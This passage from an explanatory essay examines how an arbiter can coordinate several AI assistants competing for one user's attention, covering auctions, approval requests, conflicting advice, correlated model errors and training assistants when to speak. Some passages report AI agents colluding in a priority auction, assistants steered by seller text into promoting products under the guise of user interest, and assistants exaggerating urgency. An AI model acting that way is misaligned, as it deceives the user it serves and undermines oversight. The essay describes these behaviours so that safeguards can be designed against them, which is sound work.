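Zhou and colleagues' full mechanism cancels the benefit of being selected, charges each agent for the loss its selection causes the others, and checks a random sample of outcomes. They prove that honest reporting is then the only best choice. In a test where the models could see the expected payoff of each possible report, 0.8% crossed the cutoff, compared with 75.3% under the scoring rule alone. A simpler version without the charge did nearly as well at 2.1%, and chose exactly the right agents more often, in 92.5% of cases compared with 85.5% for the full mechanism. Cancelling the benefit of selection therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

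### When the charge misses its target

The proof assumes the system controls everything an agent gains from being selected. A travel company's commission comes from outside the system, so the arbiter can't cancel it. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a small leftover benefit can make exaggeration worthwhile again near the cutoff.

The charge must also matter to whoever shapes the assistant's behavior. If the charge is in points that the maker never looks at, nothing deters any assistant from reporting 1,000. If it is in real money, the maker might add it to the user's subscription. Points from a limited budget have some effect, because an assistant that spends them today has fewer tomorrow. But it may also report less than the true value to save points.

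Even truthful bids can produce the wrong order. Suppose a booking is worth 8 units to the travel company and 2 to the user, while preventing a fraud is worth 5 to the bank and 50 to the user. The travel company wins because the auction ranks bids by their value to the companies, but an arbiter that works for the user should rank them by their value to the user.

Bidders may also cooperate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three AI agents competed for processor time and could pay for priority. One agent's log includes a plan to ally with a second so that the third would get no cheap hours. In the auction above, the winner would pay 2 instead of 5 if the second assistant agreed to report zero. A company that makes both assistants could arrange this without negotiation.

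Because of these problems, auctions are most promising when one organization runs all the assistants and wants the same outcome as the user, as with a team's coding agents. For assistants from competing companies, a reputation based on the user's own judgments seems safer, because it measures value to the user directly.

### Commercial influence on requests

The owner of an arbiter could be tempted to sell priority. Anderson and de Palma compare a gatekeeper that sells access to people's attention with individuals who set their own price. Both prices are high enough to end congestion, but the gatekeeper ignores how much messages annoy people, and individuals ignore how much senders would gain. The gatekeeper produces the better overall result when the annoyance is moderate, but it lets too many messages through when it is severe. The gatekeeper also keeps the revenue instead of passing it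 to the person whose attention it sells.

Sellers may influence an assistant's request even if nobody has paid the arbiter or the assistant's maker. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a provider who controlled only the text about its own product could steer an otherwise loyal assistant toward promoting it, and that simulated users then chose the product more often. An assistant can therefore pass on a seller's priorities while presenting them as the user's. An arbiter could require assistants to disclose any known commission and keep sales offers out of the highest priority levels, but assistants could not disclose influence they had failed to detect.

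### Repeated requests for approval

Requests for approval carry an additional risk because the answer may allow an assistant to spend money or delete files. A sender can keep asking until a tired or distracted user agrees. MCP requires a way to decline, but it suggests that a server might ask again later if the user closes the question without answering, and it sets no limit on how often.

An arbiter can count repeated requests for the same permission as one. If the user declines, it can hold further requests for that permission until something relevant changes. It should never treat silence as approval. Reducing routine approvals also matters, because something like alarm fatigue can make people approve requests carelessly.

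### Alerts that bypass the arbiter

Every arbiter will sometimes hold a message that should have gone through, which is a reason to let certain safety alerts bypass it. Those alerts would then also reach the user if the arbiter crashed. But a sender with an exemption avoids every budget, deposit and discount, so every sender has a reason to claim one. If they all used the bypass, the user would receive as many messages as they would without an arbiter.

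Whether an exemption is worthwhile depends on how often the arbiter is wrong. Suppose that missing a real fraud alert does 1,000 units of harm, a needless interruption does 10, and the arbiter wrongly holds 1% of real alerts but stops all the false ones. Letting alerts bypass the arbiter then prevents an average of 10 units of harm per real alert. That equals the harm from one false alert, so the exemption is worthwhile only if at least half the alerts are real. If the arbiter holds 10% of real alerts, the exemption is worthwhile with up to ten false alerts for each real one. Many more fraud detectors would meet this standard than the first, which few would meet.

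The exemption should therefore cover a narrow kind of event, such as an unrecognized payment above a certain amount, rather than everything a bank sends. Someone other than the sender should approve it, as Apple does for critical alerts on the iPhone. The arbiter can still record each use, ask the user afterwards whether the alert was justified, and withdraw the exemption from a company that misuses it. A strict cap on the number of exempt alerts would be dangerous because it might block a genuinely urgent one.

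## What to do when assistants give contradictory advice

The writer may get conflicting advice from two assistants even if every assistant reports honestly how urgent its messages are and every message arrives at a good moment. The best response depends on what the assistants disagree about.

### Facts, goals and actions

Suppose the banking assistant reports a card payment as fraud, while the travel assistant reports that the same payment is a deposit for a hotel it booked last week. The assistants disagree about a fact, and a program or a person can find out which one is wrong by comparing the payment with the booking.

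The calendar assistant advises going to the meeting and the travel assistant advises moving it, perhaps because they disagree about the user's goals. Both may have the right fare, departure time and list of attendees. More research on flights won't settle the disagreement if one assumes that the user cares most about keeping appointments and the other assumes that the user cares most about saving money.

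In other cases the assistants agree about the facts and the goals, but their plans can't both be carried out. If the payment really is fraudulent, the banking assistant will advise blocking the card at once, and the travel assistant will advise using it to buy the ticket before the airline's hold runs out. The writer wants both a safe account and a cheap ticket. The plans clash only because they involve the same card, so paying with another card solves the problem.

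Some apparent contradictions between assistants don't need to be resolved. *Doc2CI* (2026) tested language models on writing configuration files for building and testing software, and examined a sample of cases in which one model's file closely matched a reference file and another's did not. Only 21% of these cases were genuine failures. The rest included pairs of valid files that differed only in form. Two coding assistants that propose different files may both be right, and the user may not need to hear about the difference.

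### The Überlingen collision

The best-known case of contradictory advice from two safety systems ended in a collision. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing had two pilots aboard.

According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, one controller in Zurich was responsible for the whole area. A late arrival at another airport forced the controller to keep moving between two screens ten feet apart. The main telephone system and a visual alert for converging aircraft were both off for maintenance. A German controller who saw the danger called Zurich three times but could not get through.

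Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. In the last 50 seconds, the crews received these messages:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | System: traffic nearby | System: traffic nearby |
| 43 | Controller: descend | – |
| 36 | System: climb | System: descend |
| 29 | Controller: descend quickly | – |
| 22 | – | System: descend faster |
| 8 | System: climb faster | – |

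The Tupolev's crew had already decided to descend when the system told them to climb. A copilot with no assigned duties on the flight pointed out the contradiction, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, but it was approaching from the left. The Boeing's pilots also descended, as the system told them to. They reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was busy with the late arrival. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

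Each crew was following its own airline's procedures. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and the collision-avoidance system as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual clearly required pilots to follow the system. The manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, and investigators thought pilots could take this to mean that the controller came first. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that international rules were also ambiguous, so regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

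The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had given priority to the same source, either the system or the controller. If they had followed the system, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. The controller had told only the Tupolev to move, so if they had followed the controller instead, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above it.

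A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its rules so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*.

### When fixed precedence works

The system issues a resolution advisory about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the pilots then have five seconds to reach the required rate of climb or descent. That leaves no time to ask the controller which instruction is right. The advisory is also evidence that the controller's plan has failed, because the system issues one only when the aircraft are no longer safely separated.

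The other reason to follow the advisory is that the two aircraft receive coordinated instructions. The instruction to climb is safe because the other aircraft has an instruction to descend. A pilot who ignores it, even for a good reason, makes the other crew's correct response dangerous. FlightGlobal quotes the German investigators' conclusion that the system's design allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it. The rule covers only vertical movement to avoid another aircraft, and terrain warnings still take priority.

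The contradictory advice the writer gets rarely meets these conditions. The airline is holding the fare for 20 minutes, which is long enough to check most facts. The assistants have not coordinated their advice, so what the higher-ranked one recommends may not fit what the others are doing. No assistant is the best source on everything, either. A rule that put the bank first would make sense for a suspicious payment but not for choosing between a flight and a meeting.

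A precedence rule can also fail, as it did over Überlingen, if two parts of a system apply different rules. For example, if a phone ranks the calendar assistant first and a lead assistant ranks the travel assistant first, the system could both confirm the meeting and buy the ticket.

Fixed precedence could still be useful for temporary safeguards. If the banking assistant suspects fraud, it could be allowed to freeze the card even if the other assistants advise against it, because the writer can unfreeze it a minute later.

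### Weighing two opinions about a fact

For slower decisions about facts, an arbiter can use each assistant's track record. Suppose the banking assistant judges 90% of disputed payments correctly and the travel assistant 70%. Assume also that a disputed payment is equally likely beforehand to be fraudulent or legitimate, that each assistant is equally accurate in both cases, and that their errors are independent.

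The banking assistant is right and the travel assistant wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases. The reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. They therefore disagree 34% of the time, and when they do, the banking assistant is right in 27/34, or about 79%, of cases. In general, if the assistants' accuracies are a and b, the chance that the first is right when they disagree is

a(1 − b) / (a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b)

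When they agree, they are right in 63/66, or about 95%, of cases.

With only these two assistants, the best guess is always the banking assistant's answer, even when the travel assistant disagrees. The travel assistant is useful because its disagreements show which payments to check. If the writer checked every disagreement and always judged correctly, the error rate would fall from 10% to 3%, and only a third of the payments would need checking.

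Several less accurate assistants can together outweigh a more accurate one. If two assistants that are each 70% accurate contradict the banking assistant, the chance that the banking assistant is right falls to about 62%, and if three do, it falls to 41%.

As with a single fraud detector, the chance of fraud also depends on how common fraud is among disputed payments. If one in ten is fraudulent, and the banking assistant reports fraud while the travel assistant disagrees, that chance is only 30%.

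### Why agreement can be weak evidence

These figures assume independent errors, but language models often make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact effect. If two models have error rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e₁e₂ + ρ · √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

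They measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of pairs of models that judged false claims. Applying that figure to the banking and travel assistants gives:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 34% | 27% |
| Banking assistant right when they disagree | 79% | 87% |
| Both right when they agree | 95% | 91% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 6.4% |

Agreement from the travel assistant now raises confidence in the banking assistant only from 90% to 91%. Checking every disagreement would catch about a third of the banking assistant's errors instead of 70%, because the travel assistant makes most of the same errors.

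Some measurements suggest that models' errors are even more strongly correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not solve the problem.

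Choosing assistants from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues also tried reading models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. Each model's own error rate mattered more than whether the two came from the same family.

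Adding more models has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth gives

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

A panel of models with that correlation would never be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes, however many models joined it. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. These figures may be worse than they would be for questions with a clear answer, because many of the questions were ambiguous and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

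The benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) does have definite answers, and the result is similar. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote often chose a wrong answer that more models had given. No method of choosing among answers can help when every model is wrong. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), this happened on 5.2% of one set of math problems, but on none of 130 graduate-level science questions.

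An assistant adds little evidence by repeating its answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed repeated answers from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to difficult science questions. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Assistants may also share a source. If the travel and calendar assistants both read the departure time in the same outdated email, their agreement should count as one opinion. Shared sources can be harder to spot on the web. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that AI search engines cited for the same prompt and found that 85% of the comparisons had no page in common. But different pages can repeat one original mistake, as many websites did with the "23 minutes" figure for interruptions. An arbiter should therefore compare the assistants' sources as well as their conclusions.

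Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answer. The arbiter asks each assistant about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both assistants accept both "the payment was fraudulent" and "the payment was legitimate", they share at least one error. The test misses assistants that are consistent but wrong, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

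### How people respond to conflicting advisers

An arbiter could leave this weighing to the user, but experiments suggest that people do it poorly. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people make 50 predictions each, with one, three or five AI advisers. Depending on the group, participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a date again. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, read the advice with short explanations, and answered again. Each adviser was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for participants' first answers.

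In the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Three advisers also helped in the dating task but made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers were no better than three.

Disagreement among the advisers made people follow the majority less, whether the majority was right or wrong. In the income task with three advisers, people who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when the advisers unanimously recommended it, but only 46% of the time when one dissented. People who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when the advisers unanimously recommended a wrong one, and 60% of the time when one dissented.

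When all the advisers agreed, average confidence in one task rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6, but when they disagreed it fell from 3.47 to 3.26. When five advisers split three to two, confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17, and accuracy did not improve significantly in any task. The advisers were simple prediction programs with explanations written by a language model. The disputed cases may also have been harder than the others, so disagreement may not explain all of these differences.

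In the first experiment of *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 428 people judged whether 20 movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw another person's judgment. This made them less likely to follow the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer to decide when the second opinion often contradicted the AI.

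A second experiment, with 516 people, labeled the same second opinions as coming from either a person or another AI. The label did not significantly change how much people relied on the first AI. Two of the four groups with second opinions were less accurate than the group without them.

The median participant in the first experiment spent 176 seconds on it, or less than nine seconds per review, which is too little time to read nearly 300 words. The results may therefore apply more to people who skim conflicting advice than to people who study it. They are still relevant to a writer who wants to get back to a document.

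Better explanations may not help much. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested increasingly detailed displays of AI advice. The displays changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those.

### Four ways to handle a contradiction

| Policy | Attention it takes | Main risk | Best use |
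|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence | None | The higher-ranked assistant is wrong | Decisions within seconds, temporary safeguards |
| Settling it first | Little or none | The user never learns of an important disagreement | Facts that software can check |
| Showing both with reasons | Reading and comparing both | The user rejects the better advice | Important decisions to which the user can add knowledge |
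| Asking the user | Answering one question | The question leaves out something important | The user's priorities |

When assistants disagree about whether the writer should attend the meeting, they can show the writer both arguments. They can instead ask whether catching tonight's flight matters more than attending, and then work out the rest themselves.

Microsoft offers two of these policies in Researcher, its report-writing tool. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) describes Critique, the default, in which one company's model reviews another's draft before the user sees it. The alternative, Council, shows the models' reports side by side, with a summary of where they agree and differ. Microsoft reports that Critique scored 7 points higher on a test of 100 research tasks than the best system in the test's original paper. This suggests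 that settling differences first can produce better reports, but the score doesn't show how often the review removed a disagreement the reader would have wanted to see.

Whether to ask the user about a factual disagreement depends largely on what the user knows. Suppose the writer can tell with 99% accuracy whether a payment was theirs. When the two assistants disagree and their errors are independent, asking raises the chance of a right decision from 79% to 99%. If a wrong decision would do 100 units of harm, asking prevents about 20 on average, which justifies even the 10 units of harm from interrupting a difficult paragraph. If it would do 20 units, asking prevents about 4, which justifies a 3-unit interruption at the next break, provided that waiting does little harm. If it would do 10 units, asking prevents only about 2, so the arbiter should settle the matter itself.

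Asking a user who has no special knowledge to settle a disagreement can make the decision worse. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people whose first answer differed from the advisers' majority ended up right only about half the time. If assistants disagree about which of two software libraries is faster, for example, a coding assistant should run a test instead of showing a nonprogrammer both arguments.

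Disagreements about goals are different, because the user decides what their goals are. If a lead assistant decided that the meeting mattered more and deleted the fare message, the writer would save a minute of reading but wouldn't know there had been a choice to make. Having the assistants debate first might not prevent this. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites research in which groups of AI agents converged more strongly than groups of people, and warns that this could erase the differences in priorities that the agents were meant to represent. People may also mind disagreements about goals less, since participants in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) were more receptive to conflicting AI answers when they had asked for advice.

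An arbiter can save most of the user's attention without hiding the disagreement. It could settle inexpensive, reversible matters itself and keep a short record of each that the user can open later, such as "The assistants disagreed about a $12 payment, which matched your hotel booking." It should tell the user before acting if the decision would be expensive, hard to undo, or dependent on a preference the user has never stated.

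The flight and the meeting satisfy all three of those conditions. The arbiter could look up the relevant facts, such as whether there is a later flight, then ask the writer one question that includes them before the writer has to leave. If the writer doesn't answer in time, the meeting should stay as scheduled, because the writer has not approved moving it or buying a ticket.

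## Training assistants to share a person's attention

An arbiter can only sort the messages it receives, and it would receive fewer if the travel assistant had learned not to report small savings. Researchers have begun to train assistants to judge when to speak, but mostly one assistant at a time.

### Rewarding help and charging for the interruption

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, describe an assistant that follows a meeting, a lecture or a conversation and offers help nobody has asked for. Its goal is to make this quantity as large as possible:

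J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · (R_help − λ · C_intr) ]

At each moment t, R_help is the value of the help, C_intr is the penalty for an unnecessary or badly timed interruption, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts. The factor γ gives later moments less weight. Suppose a message offers 5 units of help and has an interruption penalty of 3, while staying silent scores zero. The assistant should send the message if λ is 1, since it scores 2, but not if λ is 2, since it then scores −1.

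Xie and colleagues trained their model with a cruder reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well. Here a program checked the format and whether the help came at an appropriate time. Another language model then rated the help from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the user's need, how plausible it was and how necessary it was. The reward does not include λ, and nobody measured how much an interruption disrupted the user.

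The assistant's decision model, IntentFlow, first learned from about 100,000 synthetic examples. Xie and colleagues also collected about 2,100 real sessions with 143 users, and had the people involved or others who knew the subject correct the labels. They used 2,000 sessions for reinforcement learning and kept 100 for the test, in which users needed help on 41.9% of the turns. The scores show the percentage of turns each model handled correctly:

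| Model | Help needed | No help needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentFlow | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 83.3 | 78.3 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 66.5 | 88.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 38.9 | 93.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before this training | 28.8 | 88.9 | 58.9 |

IntentFlow started from the model in the last row, so training clearly helped. Its lead over Gemini-3-Flash came entirely from staying silent more reliably when no help was needed. On those turns, Gemini's accuracy fell from 96% at the start of a conversation to 73% after about half an hour, while IntentFlow's fell from 87% to 81%. But IntentFlow, unlike the other models, was trained on sessions from the same collection as the test.

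An accuracy of 85% may still be too low for everyday use. Sixty turns took about half an hour, so at the same error rate, a user who needed nothing in that time would get about nine unnecessary messages.

### Learning a range of good moments

Xie and colleagues label each turn as needing help or not, but there are often several suitable moments to help. For example, the travel assistant could mention the fare now or in five minutes. If it learned by copying examples that each had a single correct time, training would penalize it for choosing another time that was just as good.

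*ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by marking a range of acceptable turns. Its assistant follows a conversation between a professional and a client and proposes software actions. A language model read each whole conversation and marked when each action would have been ready. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 5,647 customer-support conversations and, separately, on 774 mortgage consultations. In the version with the best balance, the reward combined agreement with the marked actions and a judge model's rating of timing. The timing rating's weight rose to 30% during training.

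On customer support, 25.2% of that version's proposed actions met the timing standard, versus 22.7% for the best commercial model, which had only been given instructions. But 10.9% of the actions it marked as ready were false triggers, versus 6.3% for that commercial model and 1.7% for the most cautious one. On an index combining timing with the choice of action, Ding and colleagues' models came first and second on customer support, but the better one came fourth on mortgages. A version trained by copying examples came last on customer support.

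The timing standard also accepts any action that comes no later than some turn at which it was ready, so an action proposed 20 turns too early counts as well timed. That may be harmless when software prepares a form in the background, but a person who gets a question 20 turns too early has to answer it without the relevant facts or remember it until later.

### Learning preferences from simulated people

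People also differ in when they want to hear from an assistant, and a new assistant knows little about its user. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach assistants about such preferences in advance. They used GPT-4.1 to write a week of activities for each of 1,000 invented people, with profiles based on US census data, and to simulate how each would react to an assistant's suggestions, which produced about 100,000 training examples.

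From these, a model small enough for a phone learned to recognize five kinds of preference: when to speak, which subjects matter, how much control the user keeps, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to the setting. It then adjusted to each user through *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs, without retraining it. The user could accept, reject or ignore a suggestion, rate it, and explain what was wrong.

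The main measure of timing was how often the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user would have accepted. The match rate was 14.0% for the untrained model, 39.3% after training on responses alone, and 81.7% after training that included the kinds of preference. Steering raised it to 87.5%, close to the 89.6% from retraining the model on each user's feedback.

This improvement looks larger than it is because the untrained model started so low. One of two simple rules, always speaking or never speaking, must be right at least half the time, so the untrained model did much worse than a rule that ignores the user.

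The result also depended heavily on which model simulated the user. The match fell from 87.5% to 54.6% when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced GPT-4.1 in that role, and to 40.4% with Llama-3.1-70B, again worse than the better of the two simple rules. The assistant had apparently learned more about how GPT-4.1 simulates people than about people themselves.

Xuan and colleagues also tested the assistant with 34 real participants, who read storyboards of everyday situations and chose between two responses. They preferred the personalized one 62% of the time. In a second part, people whose assistant adapted to their feedback rated trust and satisfaction higher on average than people whose assistant did not, but the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. Reading a storyboard is also quite different from being interrupted.

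### Deciding when to speak without a language model

An assistant that watches for a good moment has to keep checking. One published system checks every 15 seconds and runs a language model each time, even if it then stays silent. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller model for these checks instead.

Their model represents the user's activity as a graph. Each event, such as editing a file, connects to the events before and after it and to the files, applications and web pages involved. If the user returns to the same script four times, all four events connect to the same point in the graph. The model passes information along these connections, then scores whether the user needs help now and which items the help should be about. A language model runs only when the first score is high enough.

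Each check takes about 11 milliseconds on a server and 14 on a laptop. The graph model scored an event that called for help higher than one that did not 73.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the best language model tested in this role and 50% for guessing. The graph model did less well at recognizing moments when every suggestion would be unwelcome, at 63.9%.

Liu and colleagues then combined the graph model with 14 language models. The F1 score for suggestions, which penalizes both false alarms and missed opportunities, rose for all 14, by 16.7 points on average. Most of the gain seems to have come from better context. Letting the language models speak at every event, with the same context, lowered the score by only 3.2 points, while replacing the chosen context items with random ones lowered it by 8.6. A judge model scored the suggestions, so these figures don't measure whether real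 users would have welcomed them.

The same graph model worked with all 14 language models without retraining, which suggests that a phone or laptop could run one such model for all its assistants, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. Their model estimates whether the user needs help, so a device with several assistants would still need a way to choose which one should help.

### What a separate reward leaves out

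None of these four studies trained two assistants that shared a user. Their results would not simply scale up to several assistants, because a reward for one assistant's message doesn't account for how that message affects the others.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) studies the same problem in computer networks, where each router sends its traffic along the quickest path. In one example, two routers each send one packet, either over a shared link or over a private route with a delay of 2 units. The shared link has a delay of 1 unit if one packet uses it, but a total delay of 8 if both do. The shared link is therefore quicker for each packet if the other stays off it, but if both use it, their total delay is 8 instead of the 4 they would have had on the private routes. In simulated networks, this selfish routing caused up to 32% more delay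 per packet than routing with rewards designed for the whole network.

One such reward is the *difference reward*, which is the user's total benefit with a message minus the total without it:

Dᵢ = G(with message i) − G(without message i)

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an early version as the amount the total would have changed if an agent "had never existed".

Suppose the writer has time to deal with two messages before leaving. The fare is worth 5 units and the reminder 4, for a total of 9. The coding assistant then sends a suggestion worth 3. The writer reads it first and misses the fare:

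| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Fare | 5 | 0 |
| Reminder | 4 | 4 |
| Coding suggestion | – | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

If the coding assistant were rewarded for the value of its own message, it would receive 3 units and learn to send more messages. The difference reward is 7 − 9 = −2, which teaches it to wait. That reward equals the suggestion's value of 3 units minus the 5 units lost on the fare. An auction would charge the sender for that loss.

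Giving every assistant the total as a shared reward would also take the harm into account. But the calendar assistant would then get 7 instead of 9 for an identical reminder, because of something the coding assistant did. With many assistants, each one's effect on the total would be hard to separate from the others'. The difference reward removes much of this noise. An assistant that raises its difference reward also raises the user's total, because the part subtracted doesn't depend on what that assistant does. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that any reward of this form is aligned with the total, and that agents usually learn from it more easily than from a shared one.

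This method can still go wrong when two assistants learn at the same time. Suppose the travel and calendar assistants both report a delayed flight. The news is worth 6 units and reading each message subtracts 1, so the total is 4. With only one message the total would be 5, so each assistant gets a reward of −1. If both then stay silent the next time a flight is delayed, the writer won't hear about it. Having the assistants take turns learning would solve this, because once one had stopped reporting delays, the other would get a reward of 5 for continuing.

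### Estimating what would have happened

The difference reward requires knowing how the afternoon would have gone without the message, but the writer lives through it only once. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how researchers assign credit in training, says they can either run the situation again without the action or use a model to estimate the result.

For teams of language models, rerunning a conversation is a good way to judge the value of a single message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces one message in a recorded conversation between agents, lets the team continue from there, and compares the outcomes. With four continuations for each alternative message, the method's rankings of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the messages' value. When the method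 was used in training, a two-agent team scored 8.28 points higher on a mathematics test than with the stronger of two existing methods.

This works because the written record contains everything that affects the agents' next step. Chen and colleagues give no guarantee when something relevant is missing from the record and can't be resampled from a known distribution. A person's attention is one such case, because no log contains the half-formed sentence the writer had in mind at two o'clock, and the writer can't return to that moment and read a different message.

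Even for software, the method takes a lot of computation. A conversation of ten messages needs 160 partial reruns if each message has four alternatives and each alternative has four continuations. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, notes that the computation grows with both the length of the record and the number of messages.

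*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses a comparison that takes less computation, removing a whole agent. The method often improved pairs of models on mathematics problems, though the gains varied. For the writer, this comparison would show whether the travel assistant is worth having, but not whether its two o'clock message was worth sending.

An arbiter could instead hold back a random share of unimportant messages and compare the afternoons with and without them. This estimates an average effect and needs a lot of data. Suppose a kind of message lowers the user's benefit by 2 units, and the benefit varies between afternoons with a standard deviation of 10. Estimating the effect with a standard error of 1 requires 200 afternoons with the message and 200 without. Pooling data from many users would make this feasible, but the result would describe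 a typical user and might not fit the writer.

### How feedback can teach the wrong lesson

Because the full effect of a message is hard to measure, assistants usually learn from simpler signals, such as whether the user dismissed it. But people also dismiss useful messages. For example, the writer might read "leave in 15 minutes" on the lock screen, swipe it away and leave on time. Suppose people dismiss 90% of useless messages and 70% of useful ones, and half of all messages are useless. A dismissal then raises the chance that a message was useless from 50% to only 56%.

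When a user ignores a suggestion, Xuan and colleagues' assistant counts that as evidence against the suggestion. They call this a practical approximation and acknowledge that the user may have been distracted, seen no urgency or been with other people. What the user does next, such as leaving for a meeting, would be a better signal, but the assistant can't always observe it.

Learning from dismissals is most dangerous for rare emergencies. Suppose one fraud alert in 50 is real, a real alert saves the user 100 units, and a false one loses them 1. The alerts are worth sending because they gain the user about 1 unit each on average. But 55% of users will find no real fraud among their first 30 alerts. An assistant trained only on those users' reactions would learn to stop sending alerts, and it would then get no evidence that this was a mistake.

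Xuan and colleagues limit how strongly feedback can steer their assistant, and they let old feedback fade so that the assistant drifts back toward its original behavior. Both measures would help, but the assistant could still be silent when the fraud happens. It seems safer to learn the value of such alerts from many users, and to let one person's dismissals change only how the alert looks or sounds.

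Training with simulated users avoids some of these problems, because a simulated user can explain every reaction, but the simulated user may be too patient. With Llama-3.1-70B as the user, the interactions of Xuan and colleagues' assistant got their highest quality rating, 0.946 out of 1, even though only 40% of the assistant's timing decisions were right. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the user, the assistant's timing was better, but the rating was only 0.619. Training on the more forgiving user's ratings would do little to improve an assistant's timing.

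### When separately trained assistants meet

Assistants from different companies would probably first run together on the writer's phone. Each may have learned to interrupt at a rate that is acceptable to a user with nothing else to answer. If four assistants followed the same conversation, each with IntentFlow's error rate, a user who needed nothing would get about 36 unnecessary messages in half an hour.

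The feedback each assistant receives would also depend on how the others behave. After ten questions from the coding assistant, the writer may dismiss the next message without reading it. If that message is about the fare, the travel assistant learns to stay silent. If the coding assistant later becomes quieter, the writer has more patience, and the other assistants may learn to interrupt more.

One possible solution is for the arbiter to tell each assistant how valuable a message must currently be to justify interrupting the user. In the example with the fare, it would give the coding assistant a threshold of 5 units, and an assistant with a suggestion worth 3 would wait. Developers could train an assistant alone with thresholds that vary at random, so that it learned to respond to competition from assistants it had never encountered. The assistant would need no information about the others'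 messages. This proposal depends on the arbiter estimating the threshold reasonably well.

### Written norms

Developers also describe in writing how their models should behave. In an October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions a commitment to optimize responses "for user benefit and not revenue". Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it "plays a crucial role in our training process". A written norm can affect a model's behavior only through training or the model's instructions, so written norms and learned behavior are not really alternatives.

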